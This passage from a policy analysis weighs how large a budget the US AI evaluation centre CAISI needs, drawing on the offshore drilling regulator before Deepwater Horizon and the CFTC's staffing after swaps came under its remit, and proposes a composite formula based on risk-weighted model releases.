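Concentration makes it easier for an industry to organise its own oversight. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six developers joined the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence and that the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could take work off CAISI, and its spending would belong in the numerator. But six firms that set and check their own standards have an interest in lenient ones, so the government would have to check the body's work.

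### Sixty inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico

Two American regulators have overseen booms with flat resources. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) inspected offshore oil and gas operations until 2010. *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memorandum by the majority staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, reports that MMS had 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded that April. It had employed nearly as many in 1985. Between 1985 and 2009, the number of producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 to 602, and deepwater oil production rose by 2,000 per cent. According to ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium, a national commission later found that MMS's funding stayed static through two decades of dramatic growth in deepwater drilling.

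The denominators would have given very different signals:

- **Deepwater wells.** Each inspector had about one in 1985 and ten in 2009.
- **Deepwater oil.** Production per inspector rose about 21-fold.
- **All facilities.** Most stood in shallow water, where numbers changed far less, so this count would have shown little.
- **Revenue from the whole Gulf.** Declining shallow fields offset part of the deepwater boom, so the trend would have looked milder than it was.
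- **Expected harm.** The official estimate would have given no cause for concern.

Before the Deepwater Horizon drilled BP's Macondo well, MMS assessed the environmental risk of the leases that included it. MMS put the most likely size of a large spill at 4,600 barrels and projected at most 26,500 barrels spilled from six of the proposed lease sales over 40 years. Macondo released roughly four million barrels. The most likely size was also the wrong figure for estimating expected harm, which depends on the average size, and the average can be much larger. If MMS had allowed a 1 in 100 chance that a large spill would reach four million barrels, the average would have been about 45,000 barrels, nearly ten times the most likely size.

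A ratio that counted deepwater wells would have shown that inspectors were falling behind. In February 2010 the Interior Department asked for money for only six more. It is less clear that more inspectors would have prevented the disaster. Between 2001 and 2004 MMS received several reports that questioned the reliability of blowout preventers, the valves and cutters meant to seal a well in an emergency, but it did not tighten its rules in response. An MMS engineer who reviewed drilling applications testified that nobody had told him to look for proof that the cutters would work, and sixty more inspectors with the same instructions might well have missed the same fault.

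### A market seven times as large

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, standard contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Its chairman, Gensler (2011), said in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Appropriations Subcommittee on Financial Services* that its staff had fallen from a peak of 634 in 1992 to about 440 in 2007 and 2008. By the end of fiscal 2010 the staff had risen to 682. Over the ten years to 2010, futures trading volume grew more than fourfold and the number of actively traded contracts more than ninefold. A year earlier, the CFTC (2010) had given these multiples as nearly fivefold and sevenfold, so the exact figures are uncertain.

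Congress then gave the agency a second market to regulate, the market for swaps. These are private contracts in which two parties exchange payments. Nobody had regulated them before 2010, and they played a central part in the 2008 financial crisis. The 25 largest bank holding companies held swaps with a notional value (the sum on which the payments are calculated) of $277 trillion, compared with about $36 trillion for the futures market. Gensler asked for 983 staff, 37 per cent more than his current budget would support, to cover a remit that he said had grown more than sevenfold.

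Even if Congress had granted the whole request, the notional value per employee would have risen from $53 billion to $318 billion. Keeping the old ratio would have taken about 5,900 people. Gensler asked for far fewer because he based his request on a list of duties and the number of firms each would involve.

| Duty | Staff and firms before | Staff requested and firms expected | Staff per firm |
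|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers and brokers | 82 for 127 | 112 for about 300 | 0.65, falling to 0.37 |
| Clearinghouses, which guarantee trades | 40 for 14 | 70 for 20 or 21 | 2.9, rising to about 3.4 |
| Exchanges and trading platforms | 40 for 16 | 100 for 46 to 56 | 2.5, falling to about 2 |

Staff per firm would have fallen by less than half in one case and risen in another, while staff per dollar of notional value fell sixfold. Part of the saving for dealers came from the National Futures Association, a self-regulatory body that Gensler hoped would register and examine them. He also gave the senators some industry-size ratios for perspective, though he did not use them to calculate his request. One compared the $308 million he was requesting with the $814 billion annual revenue of the 25 bank holding companies. That is 0.038 per cent, more than three times CAISI's funding as a share of AI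 revenue, though those banks had other supervisors too.

Before the crisis, trading volume would have shown that the CFTC had too few staff to oversee futures. But the CFTC supervised no swap dealers, so any measure limited to the markets it regulated would have missed swaps. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI. Counting only the models a law covers, or only those on sale, leaves out models that companies use internally and may leave out open-weight models.

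The CFTC's funding grew slowly even after the financial crisis had shown the need for more. In May 2014 Mark Wetjen, then leading the agency, told senators that appropriations had still not kept up with trading volume and the agency's new duties, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Wetjen testifies on CFTC's needs* (2014).

### Pricing the task list

Gensler's method needs no denominator. IFP applied it to CAISI by collecting the duties that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and a Commerce Department announcement had given the centre, then estimating the staff for each. It consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. For an "equipped" CAISI, one able to do everything on the list, the work came to:

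- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to monitor the field and run the evaluations
- $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and coordinate with industry
- $3.5 million to bring frontier AI experts into government

IFP estimated that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 for benefits and overheads. It started with $52 million for the four kinds of work, then added one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and a 10 per cent buffer. It added 10 per cent of that subtotal for contracting and 8 per cent for computing, for a total of up to $84 million a year. These steps give only $74 million to $79 million, so the rest must come from something else, perhaps the centre's leadership. Removing the buffer, contracting and computing from the $84 million leaves about $65 million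 for staff, enough for about 185 people at $350,000 each.

A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million. It could run basic evaluations on new models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, but it would skip many secondary duties. The White House's request for fiscal 2027 is close to this version.

IFP's other figure, the $850 million that would match Britain's share of government spending, is ten times the cost of the task list. With the same split between staff and other costs, it would employ about 1,900 people, roughly 1,700 more than the listed tasks require.

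The computing line is probably the weakest part of the $84 million. Eight per cent comes to about $5.7 million, which would pay for roughly one kind of deep cyber test on 24 releases a year at the token limits the British institute now uses. Testing for biological and other risks at the same depth would take more money, unless developers supplied free access.

### Keeping a task list honest

Anyone can raise a cost estimate based on a task list by adding tasks. IFP campaigns for a larger CAISI, and the Action Plan it priced is a set of recommendations that do not bind agencies. IFP also checked its estimate against UK AISI's staffing. That makes the estimate less independent than it looks, because its $84 million is very close to the British institute's $88 million. If Britain has chosen the wrong size for its institute, IFP may have copied part of the error.

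A regulator's task list can also be too short. MMS did not require its reviewers to confirm that the cutters worked, and the CFTC had no duties on swaps, so estimating the cost of either agency's list would have produced a modest figure just before a disaster. A ratio provides an outside check. If the number of deepwater wells has risen ninefold and the cost of the task list has not changed, someone should ask whether the list is out of date.

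A good list also includes predictions that others can test. Gensler forecast how many dealers and clearinghouses would register, which anyone could later check against the register. CAISI could likewise forecast how many models it will test, how long each test should take and what it will publish. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre, recently renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. A budget ratio would be the same whether the centre published 20 evaluations or none.

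Pricing several versions of the list also helps, because the author must then say which duties would be cut first. Obernolte argued for $100 million because his bill gave CAISI too many responsibilities for $20 million. Roll Call reports that he also proposed lifting the bill's cap on "critical technical experts", then withdrew that proposal too, since nobody knew the right number. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure. A priced list, debated in public by people who would not receive the money, would have given the committee something better than round numbers to vote on.

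### The best case for each denominator

Revenue is the most up-to-date measure available, and it suits harms that grow with use, such as fraud. If a regulator of such harms has seen its budget fall tenfold as a share of industry revenue, it is probably overstretched, and it should have to explain why if it is not.

**Investment** changes before revenue does. It is the earliest indicator of new models among the common denominators, if it is measured as developers' spending on training and research. Big technology companies' capital spending is a much less precise measure.

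The number of firms and models is the denominator closest to testers' daily work. It changes slowly enough for budget cycles to keep up, and the CFTC's request shows that an existing regulator plans this way.

**Expected harm** is the only denominator that offers a basis for deciding how much money is enough. It can also reflect a danger before any company has sold a product, if the people estimating it are willing to include disasters that have not happened, which the Minerals Management Service (MMS) was not.

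One could argue for ignoring small ratios because they are normal for a new industry. According to the CFTC (2011), futures trading began in America around the time of the Civil War, and Congress took nearly 60 years to regulate it. Swaps went unregulated for about 30 years. Hiring hundreds of testers before anyone knows how to test would waste money. Fast growth also lowers the ratio when funding lags. If an AI regulator always received exactly the right budget 18 months late, and its need tripled every year, its ratio would be about a fifth of the proper one for as long as the growth lasted. That lag could explain a factor of about five in the 240-fold wholesale revenue gap, leaving a gap of about 46-fold.

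This argument is strong against the more alarming revenue and investment ratios. It is much weaker against the task list, because growth does not inflate that figure and the same administration that set the duties has funded about a fifth of their estimated cost. The historical examples are also less reassuring than they sound. Swaps went unregulated, as is normal for a young industry, and as a result they contributed to the worst financial crisis in decades. Waiting is reasonable when an industry's early failures are small enough to learn from, but people who worry about catastrophic AI risks doubt that AI's will be.

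### A composite

The denominators can be combined into an estimate of need that borrows from each what it does well. One version has three parts:

need = F + w × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

F is the fixed cost of inventing tests, writing standards and keeping experts, which a government has to pay whether it tests two models or 50. w is the cost of testing one ordinary release. Each of the m releases in a year has a risk weight r, which is one for an ordinary release, higher for a model that might cross a dangerous threshold and lower for a minor update. Neither revenue nor capital spending appears in the formula.

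IFP's costing puts F at about $62 million, which covers everything on its list except monitoring and running evaluations, plus a share of overheads. Based on the estimates Stein and colleagues collected, a body that ran only the two sensitive adversarial tests on 24 releases would need 46 to 440 people. At IFP's cost per person, w is then $0.7 million to $6.4 million a release. IFP's own allowance for monitoring and testing works out at $0.9 million a release, near the bottom of that range.

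The weights are the least certain part. Suppose six of the 24 releases are new model generations with a weight of three, and the other 18 are updates with a weight of a half. Together they count as 27 ordinary releases. This scale is steeper than the one American bank supervisors use for risky banks, but the range of possible harm is wider for AI models than for banks.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
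|---|---|---|
| Fixed scientific costs | $62 million | $62 million |
| Testing, 27 weighted releases | $18 million | $173 million |
| Need | $80 million | $235 million |
| CAISI's $15 million as a share of need | 19% | 6% |
| UK AISI's $88 million as a share of need | 110% | 37% |

By this estimate CAISI needs five to 16 times its funding, a much smaller gap than the revenue comparison with the NRC gives. UK AISI may already have enough. The two institutes could also share the work, in which case their combined $103 million would be 44 to 129 per cent of the amount needed.

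Expected harm can help check whether the total is worth paying. Under the rule from the previous section, if an extra one per cent of budget removes 0.1 per cent of the harm, $80 million is the right budget when the yearly chance of AI killing a million Americans is about 1 in 15,000, and $235 million is right when it is about 1 in 4,600. If the money is only a tenth as effective, the chances have to be about 1 in 1,750 and 1 in 590. A legislator who thinks the danger is smaller than that, and who sees little everyday harm for CAISI to prevent, has a sound reason to fund less than the full list.

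The composite also works better with a slow budget process. If the weighted number of releases grew by half every year, need would rise over 18 months by 19 per cent on the low estimate and 61 per cent on the high one, against 420 per cent for a budget tied to revenue that triples yearly. After a sudden jump in capability, like the one in 2026, the risk weights would still be wrong until somebody had tested the new models. A reserve that CAISI could draw on when a developer reports such a jump would cover part of that delay. IFP suggests using the Commerce Department's existing fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, for surges of this kind.
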